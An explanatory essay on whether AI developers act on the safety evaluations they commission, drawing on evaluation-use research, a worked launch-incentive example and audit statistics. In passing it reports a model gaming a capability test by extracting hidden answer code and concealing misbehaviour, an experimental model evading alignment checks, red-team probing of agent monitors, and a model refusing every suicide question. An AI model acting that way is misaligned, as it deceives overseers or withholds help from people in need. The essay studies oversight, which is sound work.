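# Whether AI developers act on the safety evaluations they commission

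## What is commissioned, what is promised, and what counts as acting on it

AI safety evaluations are tests and reviews of how an AI model could cause serious harm, or of whether the measures against such harm work. Researchers may ask a model questions and grade its answers, or give it a long task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and watch what it does. Other evaluations examine the company's precautions rather than the model. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, run many evaluations themselves and invite outsiders to run more. They have also published policies on what they will do if the results are bad enough.

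A commissioned evaluation is one that an organisation orders, invites or runs to inform a decision of its own. For an AI developer, the decision is usually whether to release a model, when, to whom and with what protections. The quality of a test does not determine how much it changes that decision. Outsiders can sometimes judge a test's quality from its published methods, but its effect on the decision is much harder to see.

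### Who tests, and who sees the result

Most testing happens inside the companies. According to Business Standard, developers are investing in internal evaluations that they can run throughout a model's development as well as just before launch, which gives staff time to change the training or add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as a filter on dangerous requests, a limit on who gets access, monitoring, or security around the model's files.

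Outside evaluators tend to specialise. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded what each evaluator tested for before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tested for the ability to automate AI research, for "rogue replication" and for sabotage. Apollo Research tested for covert and deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio for biological risks. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. UK AISI also works for readers outside the company, since its mission, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

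Such bodies vary in how independent they are. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates first-party evaluation (in-house) from second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent). Journalists and companies use "third party" more loosely, applying it to METR and Apollo even though both can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

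Outside testing has mostly come late. OpenAI writes that it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) since GPT-4, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. METR ran the first such exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments that also cover training and internal use.

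The developer normally sees everything an evaluator finds, while others see only what the agreement allows. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. The public may receive much less detail than the developer. After METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

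### One finding, from test to system card

In a hypothetical case, an outside biologist is testing a new model eight days before its planned launch and finds that it will guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory step that the previous model refused to explain. What happens to that finding?

NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, independent work often needs 20 or more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access also remains at the developer's discretion and often amounts to sending a model questions and reading its answers. Some behaviour appears midway through training and leaves no visible trace in the finished model, so a tester who sees only the last checkpoint will miss it.

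The biologist now has to write up the finding before the launch. UK AISI asks for a testing window long enough to check its results and report back to the developer before release, which suggests that evaluators can't count on getting one. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who hopes for more work from the same company has some incentive to soften the wording.

Inside the company, someone with authority has to read the report. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided on release after receiving a "Capability Report". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy as saying that, if they chose to go ahead, they would share the decision, the report and any internal or outside feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent oversight body) before moving forward. The biologist's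 finding could therefore reach the board, but along with a decision the two executives had already made. Other arrangements have no formal route for escalating findings. Charnock and colleagues found no escalation procedure in METR's public account of its Anthropic pilot for cases where Anthropic declined to fix what METR found.

The developer then decides how to respond to the result. It can retrain the model and test again, release it to fewer people, postpone the release, or judge the risk acceptable and launch on schedule. A result is a blocking finding if the developer treats it as a reason not to release until the problem is resolved. If the developer makes a fix, the biologist may not be able to check it, because their access may have ended by the time it is ready. In the monitoring review, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production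 safeguards, and the two groups said that they had not verified the patches. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company document its actions and its reasons, and that the verifier then retest and check whether the fix broke anything else.

The last item is the system card, the developer's public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides what to include. Evaluators may publish separately, within limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms from Apollo's agreement that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines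 to attest, Apollo may say so.

The system card is therefore a poor guide to what happened earlier. It could omit the biologist's finding even if that finding delayed the launch by a week, or include it in full even if it changed nothing.

### What counts as use

Evaluation use is any effect of an evaluation on what an organisation decides, believes or says. The standard categories of use come from research on schools and public programmes in the 1970s. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces that history.

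Instrumental use means that a finding changes a specific decision. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

Conceptual use means that a finding changes how people understand a problem without immediately changing a decision. For example, Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations look for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They failed to detect severe misalignment in an experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated cyberattack. If a safety team reads about this failure and places less trust in evaluations that find no problems, but does not change any release that month, it has used the result conceptually.

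An evaluation is used symbolically when it serves to justify a decision already made or to show diligence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies increasingly cite outside results to show governments and others that their models are safe enough to release. This is not wrong in itself, but it becomes purely symbolic if the company had already decided on the release and would have gone ahead whatever the testers found. Alkin and King describe a second form, in which an official announces an evaluation to show that something is being done while delaying the proper action.

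The boundaries between these kinds of use are not sharp. Pelz, whom Alkin and King quote, points out that evidence is clearly instrumental if it persuades someone to choose option A over B, but that the same evidence only strengthens a belief if the person had already chosen B, and becomes symbolic once that person shows it to a legislative committee. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*, a review of the field, includes a much broader definition that counts mentally processing the results as use, so a developer would be using every report that someone on its staff reads.

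The strict test, whether the decision would have differed without the finding, is better for judging whether findings change decisions. "Decision" here covers the launch date, the safeguards and the list of permitted users as well as whether to launch at all, so a small change passes. Even a large change fails if it would have happened anyway, for instance because the company's own team had found the same flaw a week earlier. For reassuring results, such as when the biologist finds nothing and the launch goes ahead as planned, the test is whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

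Outsiders can rarely run this test. They would need to know what the developer intended before the finding arrived, what else it knew, who read the report and what reasons they gave. That evidence is in decision records and board minutes. The public can count only visible responses. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) found that, of 179 outside findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. This does not give the share of findings that developers ignored, because an unannounced fix counts as no response. Counting visible responses can also overstate the influence of evaluations, because a company can credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned. Somewhat better evidence may come from Transluce, which intends to study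 in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

### Promises to act and promises to look again

One way around the problem is for the developer to say in advance what it will do. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does at each level of risk. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stated safeguards. Nine also set conditions for halting a release.

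Under a framework, the biologist's finding helps determine whether a model has reached a threshold that requires safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. This is a conditional promise to act, and in principle an outsider can catch OpenAI breaking it by showing that a model reached the threshold and was released without sufficient safeguards. In practice, OpenAI judges what counts as "meaningful" help and whether the risk has been "sufficiently" reduced.

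A conditional reassessment commitment is a promise to review a decision if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. For example, a developer might promise to reconsider public access to a model if outside tests show that its refusals fail. This binds the developer to much less than a promise to take a specific action would, because it can hold the review, change nothing and still keep its word. Such promises can be useful, because nobody can foresee every danger well enough to name the right safeguard beforehand, and a fixed response to a badly chosen trigger could itself do harm. But they are easy to make and hard to check, and five questions help in judging them.

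1. Did the developer state the condition? "If tests show that a novice can complete this task" is a condition. "If circumstances warrant" leaves the developer free to decide later whether it ever promised anything.
2. Can outsiders observe it? Charnock, Williams and colleagues, who discuss reviews that start after a jump in capability or a change in what AI agents may do, concede that many such triggers are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on the company to report them accurately and promptly.
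3. Has it occurred? A promise whose trigger never came is untested, which is different from kept. Where the trigger is a matter of degree, the two sides may disagree about whether it has come.
4. Did the review happen in time? Some triggers, such as a serious incident, arrive only after the harm. Even with an early trigger, a review that starts after the launch it was supposed to inform is late, however thorough it turns out to be.
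5. Could the review have changed the decision? This is the strict test turned towards the future. The reviewers need the authority to reverse the decision, or a line to someone who has it, and the decision must still be reversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Once it has published the model's files for anyone to download, a review can change what the company does next, but it cannot call the copies back.

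## Theories of why organisations leave evaluations unused

An organisation can order an evaluation, read it and then act as it would have without it. Researchers outside AI have tried to explain this since the 1970s, and it matters which of them is right because their explanations call for different remedies. If findings arrive too late or answer the wrong question, earlier and better-aimed tests would help. If the organisation wanted the evaluation mainly for show, better tests would change little. If it still gains from launching a product after a bad result, the remedy is to change what it stands to lose.

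### Decisions that nobody quite makes

Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor who studied the use of research for much of her career, thought that few decisions are made by one person who orders a study, reads it and acts on it. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) she distinguished seven senses in which people speak of using research, most of which do not fit that pattern. Two are forms of symbolic use: political use, in which people who have already taken sides use research to support their position, and tactical use, in which people use a study to delay action. Weiss thought that research most often had its effect through "enlightenment", a form of conceptual use in which ideas slowly spread into the way officials see a problem. She had written in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", a line quoted in *Carrie Conaway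 recommends Research for policy's sake*.

In the 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss gave five reasons why careful reports so often change nothing. Several people with competing interests usually settle a decision between them, so a finding is either used by one side against another or ignored. No evaluation answers everything a decision maker has to worry about, such as what a change would cost and who would oppose it. People often can't say in advance what information would help them; school staff tended to ask for student test scores whatever the issue was. The staff and clients of a programme are comfortable with it as it is. Finally, many decisions build up from small steps by different offices, each closing off some options, until the organisation is following a course that nobody formally chose.

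A model launch could come about in the same way. If a company has promised customers a date, reserved the computing power and moved its safety staff on to the next model, it has largely decided to launch by the time the outside biologist in the earlier example starts testing.

On this account, findings should matter most early, while options are still open, and should matter more to people who don't run the programme being evaluated. Weiss noted that the main users of an evaluation were usually senior officials, or people at other sites who were considering something similar. She accepted that the usual advice to evaluators (find the decision maker, report early, keep it short) sometimes worked in small programmes where people's interests did not differ much. Unlike the government agencies she wrote about, an AI developer has a chief executive who can call off a launch.

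Even a finding that reaches the right person in time has to persuade them. For *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas summarised 50 mental health studies in two pages each and asked officials and administrators how likely they would be to rely on each one if the issue came up. These readers applied a truth test, believing a study if its methods were sound or if it agreed with what they already knew. They also applied a utility test, which a study could pass by giving them something feasible to do or by challenging current policy. Weiss was surprised by how much a challenge to the status quo counted in a study's favour, according to *Evaluation’s Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes from a seminar with her. But her readers wanted time to rethink before they did anything differently, and she had asked them only about likely use, not actual use.

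A warning about a new AI model can easily fail the truth test. It often contradicts what the developer believes about its own product, so its credibility depends entirely on the evaluation's methods, and an evaluation that lasted four days provides little support.

A finding can also pass the truth test but fail the utility test. Weiss later studied DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Randomised evaluations found that the children were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but school districts kept the programme. Weiss and her team interviewed decision makers in 16 districts. Some had never expected an hour a week to change what teenagers did five years later, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes. They valued the programme because pupils got to know a police officer. The evaluators had measured an outcome that these decision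 makers did not much care about. Many districts cut back or dropped DARE about eight years after the first evidence.

### Evaluations that reassure an audience

Weiss's officials wanted to learn something, but Martha Feldman and James March doubted that organisations always collect information for that reason. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), they observed that organisations keep asking for more information while ignoring what they have, and collect much of it after making the decision it ought to inform. They attributed this partly to how people assign blame. Managers are blamed for lacking a fact that turned out to matter, but rarely for collecting one that did not, so they collect too much. Feldman and March also thought organisations collect information for appearances, because outsiders often can't tell whether a decision is good but can see whether the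 people making it consulted evidence. Weiss drew on their paper when she said that officials have an interest in commissioning studies and calling in experts, because good decision makers do such things.

If Feldman and March are right, a developer would commission more tests when more people are watching, without changing more of its decisions as a result. But a developer would also commission more tests if the danger were rising, so the number of tests alone can't show whether the theory is right.

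John Meyer and Brian Rowan had argued more broadly in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the procedures their society regards as proper because doing so brings trust and resources. These procedures often interfere with daily work, so organisations keep them formally but let the work diverge from them, which sociologists call decoupling. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to avoid close inspection or make it ceremonial, since a real inspection might expose the gap.

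Meyer and Rowan's "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977) contrasts organisations judged by their output, such as factories, with organisations judged by whether they follow the rules, such as schools. An AI developer seems to be both. Customers can quickly tell whether a model writes good code, but nobody can quickly tell whether the developer has kept the risk of a rare catastrophe low, so the public has to rely on safety frameworks, responsible officers and system cards. If decoupling happens, meaning that formal procedures have little effect on the actual work, it is therefore most likely on the safety side. Every launch would then have complete paperwork, but nobody could name a launch that went differently because of a test.

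Højlund (2015), in *Evaluation Use in Evaluation Systems*, applied these ideas to the European Commission. From 58 interviews and more than a hundred documents, Højlund concluded that the Commission had set up its evaluation system mainly to secure its standing by showing that it was accountable. Staff still used the findings, but mostly to make small procedural changes, because only the European Parliament and the Council could make large ones. They also usually had to wait until the Commission was designing the next programme.

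Agency theory offers a less cynical reason to evaluate. A principal, such as a funder, delegates work to an agent who has different interests and knows more about the work. *Understanding evaluation use from an organisational perspective* (Kupiec, Celińska-Janowicz and Pattyn, 2023), which reviews these theories, explains that an evaluation lets the principal check on the agent. On this view, it matters a great deal who receives the report. When an AI developer commissions a test of its own model, the developer is the agent, yet it chooses the evaluator and sees the result first. There is much more reason to expect action if the report also goes to a board or a government that can overrule the people who want to launch the model.

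Developers may use findings from in-house testing more than this suggests. Kupiec and colleagues cite the evaluation scholar Picciotto, who expects little learning when a decision maker hires an independent evaluator, and more direct use of findings when one body commissions the evaluation, carries it out and makes the decision. He thinks an organisation gets both learning and accountability only if it keeps those three roles at arm's length from each other.

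The theories of legitimacy and agency do not fully explain why some organisations that evaluate only because a funder forces them to still act on the findings, or why organisations under the same pressure use evaluations differently. Organisations can also change how they use evaluations. An education directorate of the US National Science Foundation began evaluating in the 1990s because Congress required it, and gradually made evaluation part of how it managed its programmes. Kupiec and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that outside pressure may explain why organisations start to evaluate, while their role and the kind of legitimacy they depend on explain more of what they do later. If this is right, a developer that began testing to reassure governments may come to rely on the results.

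### Warning signs that come to seem normal

Sociologist Diane Vaughan described a case in which people studied the evidence closely, and not for show, but still reached the wrong decision. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan attributed the launch to what she called the normalisation of deviance, rather than to managers knowingly breaking safety rules to meet a schedule. When a flight came back with damage, engineers analysed it, found reasons to consider the risk acceptable and recorded that judgement through the proper channels. The next safe return seemed to confirm the judgement, and slightly worse damage then seemed only a small step beyond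 what they had already accepted.

The night before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers argued against launching in such cold weather. They could not prove that the seals would fail, and after so many safe flights the burden of proof had fallen on them.

AI developers may drift from their original safety standard through a run of reasonable-looking decisions, each comparing the new model with the last one released instead of with that standard. Such drift would leave no single ignored report to find. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, raises a similar worry about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' biology work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next biology threshold,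 and thezvi agreed but wanted to know what number would have reached it. The episode is weak evidence of drift, since a careful developer would also accept a small rise that was harmless. Outsiders could tell drift from good judgement more easily if developers wrote down a limit before testing.

### A launch decision in numbers

A developer may read every evaluation result, believe it and not care about appearances, yet still find no reason to stop a launch, whatever the result. Suppose that launching a model is worth 100 units to its developer, but the model may have a severe flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000. Before testing, the developer puts the chance of such a flaw at 2%. Its test catches 80% of flaws and gives a false alarm on 10% of models without one.

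Out of 1,000 such models, 20 have the flaw, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound ones. Of the 114 flagged models, 16 are flawed, so a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 2% to about 14%. The expected loss is that chance multiplied by the size of the loss. Launching is worthwhile as long as the expected loss stays below 100.

| | Chance of a flaw | Expected loss if the developer bears 1,000 | Expected loss if it bears 500 |
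|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2% | 20 | 10 |
| No flag | 0.45% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Flag | 14% | 140 | 70 |

If the developer bears the whole loss, the test works as intended. The developer launches an unflagged model and stops a flagged one, because 140 is more than the launch is worth.

If the developer bears only 500 of the 1,000 and other people bear the rest, with the same model and test, its expected loss after a flag falls to 70. This is less than the 100 it gains by launching, so it launches. A flag is the worst result this test can give, so the developer would launch whatever the result. After a flag, launching leaves the developer 30 better off on average and other people 70 worse off, a net loss of 40 compared with stopping. The developer would have to bear a little over 710 of the 1,000 before a flag gave it reason to stop.

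Whether a developer acts on an evaluation can depend more on who bears the harm than on how carefully anyone reads the report. Anything the developer minds counts as its loss, including lawsuits, lost customers, resignations and its leaders' concern for the people who would be hurt. The law can make the company bear more of the harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published proposals for federal AI rules on 30 November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would stay liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) even when they had complied with the new rules. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so in the worst catastrophes it would bear only part of the loss, whatever the law required.

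The test is of some use even to the developer that bears only 500. If a repair would remove the flaw and cost 50 in delay and engineering, the developer would make it after a flag to avoid an expected loss of 70. Findings would therefore probably lead to many cheap fixes and few cancelled launches, much like the small procedural changes that Højlund found at the Commission. If a better test gave false alarms on only 1% of sound models, a flag would mean a 62% chance of a flaw and an expected loss to this developer of 310, and it would cancel the launch.

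Outsiders can't see a developer's version of these numbers, but they can ask which result would stop it. *New website analyzing AI companies model evals*, a critique from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, complained that OpenAI had not said what results would change its mind about biological risk. A developer that no result would stop may still want the test to find problems to fix, to understand the model better, or for the reason Feldman and March gave.

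### How a cheap promise becomes expensive

Suppose that, before testing, the developer that bears 500 in harm promises not to launch a flagged model. Only 114 models in 1,000 get a flag, so on average the developer loses 11.4 in forgone launches but avoids 8 in harm, a net loss of 3.4. If the promise wins goodwill worth 10 from governments, customers and recruits, it is worth making, and the developer can make it sincerely.

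By the time the test flags the model, the developer has already enjoyed most of the goodwill from its promise. Keeping the promise means giving up a launch worth 100 to avoid an expected loss of 70, a net loss of 30, up from 3.4. The developer therefore gains by breaking the promise unless the lost trust is worth more than 30. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because the developer wanted to make the promise but does not want to keep it. The launch may also have become more valuable in the meantime. If the fear of falling behind a rival had raised its value from 100 to 200, even a developer that bore the entire loss would want to go ahead after a flag.

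A developer in this position rarely has to break its word openly, because it can dispute the trigger or hold a review that changes nothing. It can also truthfully say that the flag is "probably a false alarm", since a flagged model still has an 86% chance of being sound. That doesn't justify launching, because a 14% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 140, which is worse than giving up 100. Holden Karnofsky has described the pressure that Anthropic's commitments created inside the company. InfoCom reports Amodei's argument that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

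### When a finding should change little

But a developer should not act on every result. If the test in the example gave false alarms on 40% of sound models, a flag would raise the chance of a flaw from 2% to only about 4%. The combined expected loss to everyone would be 39, so launching would be the right decision. A developer that launched despite such a flag would have weighed the evidence properly, and the case should not be counted as a neglected evaluation.

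Real tests can produce weak evidence. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual method, gave about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

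If a safety framework had required new safeguards at a time horizon of, say, 50 hours, the choice of scoring rule would have determined whether they applied. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Giving the time horizon little weight was reasonable, but it meant the conclusion depended partly on the developer's own data. METR also warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

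Although the measurement failed, it and the incidents OpenAI had shared indicated to METR that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Developers have begun to write about weak tests. Anthropic warns in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Much of its advice concerns construct validity, meaning that a test should measure what the developer wants to know. Refusal rates often fail to do this. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan recounts the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would score well but let down a person in crisis. Anthropic also recommends testing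 longer conversations, because people tend to extract harmful information step by step, and checking AI graders against human experts. It wants developers to report statistical uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from noise. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions can also change a result. The problem extends beyond safety tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found patterns that undermine the claims people draw from them.

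Almost every test falls short of this advice somewhere, so a developer could cite the advice to dismiss almost any unwelcome result. That would usually be a mistake, because imperfect tests still provide some information. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the test scores alone were misleading. But the models that scored better on the tests also tended to behave better in real use.

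A weak test is also a poor reason to relax precautions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because such tests reveal little either way. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its stronger "AI Safety Level 3" precautions. In the example, a 2% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 20 before any test, so a safeguard that removed the risk at a cost of 10 would be worth having even if the developer could not test the model at all.

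Outsiders can at least check whether a developer judges its tests consistently. If it calls a test unreliable after a bad result, it should not have cited the same test as reassurance about its previous model. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations as experiments and asking what each one measured and which claims that supports. A developer that answered those questions in writing before seeing the result would find it harder to change its mind about the test afterwards.

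## Surveys and records from other organisations

AI developers rarely show how they reached a decision. In other fields, researchers have asked officials, teachers and clinic managers for half a century what they did with evaluations, and some auditors count how many of their recommendations agencies carry out. Neither source can usually show whether a finding changed a decision, because surveys record what people remember doing or think they would do, and the auditors' counts include changes that agencies would have made anyway.

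### What people say made them use an evaluation

*Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* reviews the 65 empirical studies of evaluation use that J. Bradley Cousins and Kenneth Leithwood could find from 1971 to 1985, mostly about schools, mental health centres and social services. They sorted the influences on use into 12 factors. Six concern the evaluation: the quality of its methods, its credibility, its relevance to the decision, how clearly the evaluator communicates, what the findings are, and whether they arrive in time. The other six concern the setting: what information people need, what kind of decision they face, the politics around it, competing information, the decision makers' personal characteristics, and their commitment to evaluation.

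Cousins and Leithwood ranked the factors by multiplying the number of studies that examined each one by the share of results that showed a link with use. For example, 19 studies examined the nature of the findings, and 35 of their 45 results showed a link, giving a score of 14.8. The quality of the evaluation scored highest at 20.5, followed by the kind of decision at 16.4, and timeliness scored lowest at 5.1.

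That ranking can mislead, because a factor scores highly if many researchers have studied it. Only eight studies examined timeliness, but 7 of their 11 results (64%) showed a link. The gap between 64% and 78% is much smaller than that between 5.1 and 14.8. Political climate ranked in the middle even though every reported result showed a link. Those results may overstate its influence, since researchers who write up a case in prose seldom mention influences that made no difference.

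Most of the 19 studies reported that people accepted and used findings that matched their expectations and tended to ignore those that did not, which is the most worrying pattern for safety testing. Two studies found the opposite, and Patton and colleagues, who looked at evaluations of 20 health programmes in 1977, found that the nature of the findings made little difference. Using only expected findings will often fail the strict test. The general pattern also seems to conflict with Weiss and Bucuvalas's experiment, in which a challenge to current policy counted in a study's favour. But their readers were judging short summaries of research, and people probably find it harder to welcome a challenge to a programme they run.

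Four studies found that people used evaluations more when the evaluator worked inside the organisation, while three found no such relation. People also used evaluations more when they had taken part in them and when they stayed in regular contact with the evaluator. People used evaluations less when staff felt threatened by the results or could rely on their own observations. Sophisticated methods increased use in some studies and reduced it in others.

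Decision makers' personal characteristics, such as their role and attitudes, seemed to matter more for learning (conceptual use) than for specific decisions. They tied for third among the factors affecting learning but ranked eleventh among those affecting decisions. Relevance to the decision at hand ranked fourth for decisions and tied for last for learning. An evaluation focused on one launch might therefore influence that launch but teach the company little else, although Cousins and Leithwood offered this only as a possible reading of the result.

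Johnson, Greenseid and colleagues (2009), in *Research on evaluation use*, sorted another 41 studies, from 1986 to 2005, under the same headings. They had to add a factor for the evaluator's competence and a category for the involvement of stakeholders (people with an interest in the evaluation). They concluded that engagement and communication between evaluators and their clients were critical to meaningful use.

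Involving users is a problem for anyone who wants safety evaluators to be independent. Cousins and Leithwood recommended it too, but acknowledged that an evaluator who works closely with users might lose objectivity. If the findings became milder as a result, a company could act on a larger share of them for that reason alone.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Cousins and Leithwood acknowledged that their 65 studies contained little direct observation. Thirty-five covered past evaluations and relied mainly on the memories of decision makers, sponsors and evaluators. Nine followed evaluations as they happened, but ended too soon to show what came of the results. The other 21 were simulations, in which people typically read an invented report and rated it.

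Thirteen of those simulations measured only what Cousins and Leithwood called the potential for use, such as whether readers agreed with the evaluator's recommendations. This is a poor substitute for measuring use, because someone can agree with a recommendation and never carry it out, or reject it after learning a lot from the report. Counting agreement as use also assumes that the evaluator was right.

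People who think that good managers consult evidence have a reason to overstate how much they used. They may also understate it because they forget where an idea came from. Peta Sandison quotes Weiss's remark that information seeps into a policy maker's mind "uncatalogued, without citation". A survey could therefore miss much of the conceptual use that Weiss thought was most common.

Sandison reviewed how humanitarian agencies use evaluations in *The utilisation of evaluations*, written for ALNAP, a network of such agencies. The studies she collected reached very different conclusions. One for Sida, the Swedish aid agency, concluded that for most of the people concerned "the evaluation process could just as well have been left undone". A 2002 study of the European Commission found no case in which people considered an evaluation not at all useful. These findings may conflict less than they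 appear to, because an evaluation that helped someone only a little would not count as "not at all useful". Sandison herself thought that only a minority of evaluations brought evident changes or improvements. She added that nobody could calculate what share of its evaluations the sector used, because nobody knew how many it carried out.

Her best example of influence comes from a study of ten evaluations at the Dutch section of Médecins Sans Frontières. In every case the findings agreed with what some people in the organisation already thought, but the agency often used them to settle an internal debate, and so the evaluations "forced a decision". An outside report on an AI model could similarly help a safety team win an argument it has been losing. The report would pass the strict test even if it contained nothing new to the people who used it.

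*Mapping Evaluation Use* (Searle, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 works published since 2009 and found that little was still known about what counts as using an evaluation or how to measure it.

Many organisations track whether they have carried out evaluators' recommendations. The United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG), a network of the UN agencies' evaluation offices, studied how evaluations were used across the UN system in 2016. Its follow-up, *Evaluation Use in Practice* (2020), looked at how agencies track whether they have carried out recommendations, and called this "user uptake". It is easier to check whether an agency carried out a recommendation than whether an evaluation influenced it, but tracking misses any finding that the evaluator did not turn into a recommendation.

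### What a 77% implementation rate means

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has one of the best-documented records of what happens to its recommendations. It made 1,833 new recommendations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Its staff generally check on past recommendations at least once a year, but GAO can't force an agency to carry them out.

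According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, agencies had implemented 77% of its past recommendations within five years, against a target of 80%. GAO had previously measured the share implemented within four years, which stayed between 75% and 77% from 2020 to 2023 and fell to 70% in 2024. GAO said it added the fifth year because problems had grown more complex and often involved several agencies, which needed longer to act.

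The apparent recovery from 70% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 is probably weak evidence that agencies improved, because GAO switched from a four-year measure to a five-year one. If GAO counts from the year in which it made a recommendation, both figures describe the recommendations it made in 2020. GAO may well be right that agencies need the extra time. But readers would need the four-year figure for 2025 to tell whether the fall in 2024 continued, and GAO's summary table gives only the five-year figure.

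A single rate for the whole government also hides large differences between agencies. Legis1 (2026), a website that covers Congress, puts the Defense Department at 67% on the five-year measure and the Department of Veterans Affairs at 88%. Yet it also reports that in the year to May 2026, Veterans Affairs carried out only two of its 29 "priority" recommendations, those that GAO thinks most need the attention of an agency's leaders.

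The two figures are compatible. The 88% describes an older group of recommendations after five years, while the priority list contains only unfinished ones and covers a single year of progress. Harder recommendations accumulate on such a list as agencies complete the easier ones. Still, an agency can have a high overall rate while making slow progress on the recommendations its auditor considers most important.

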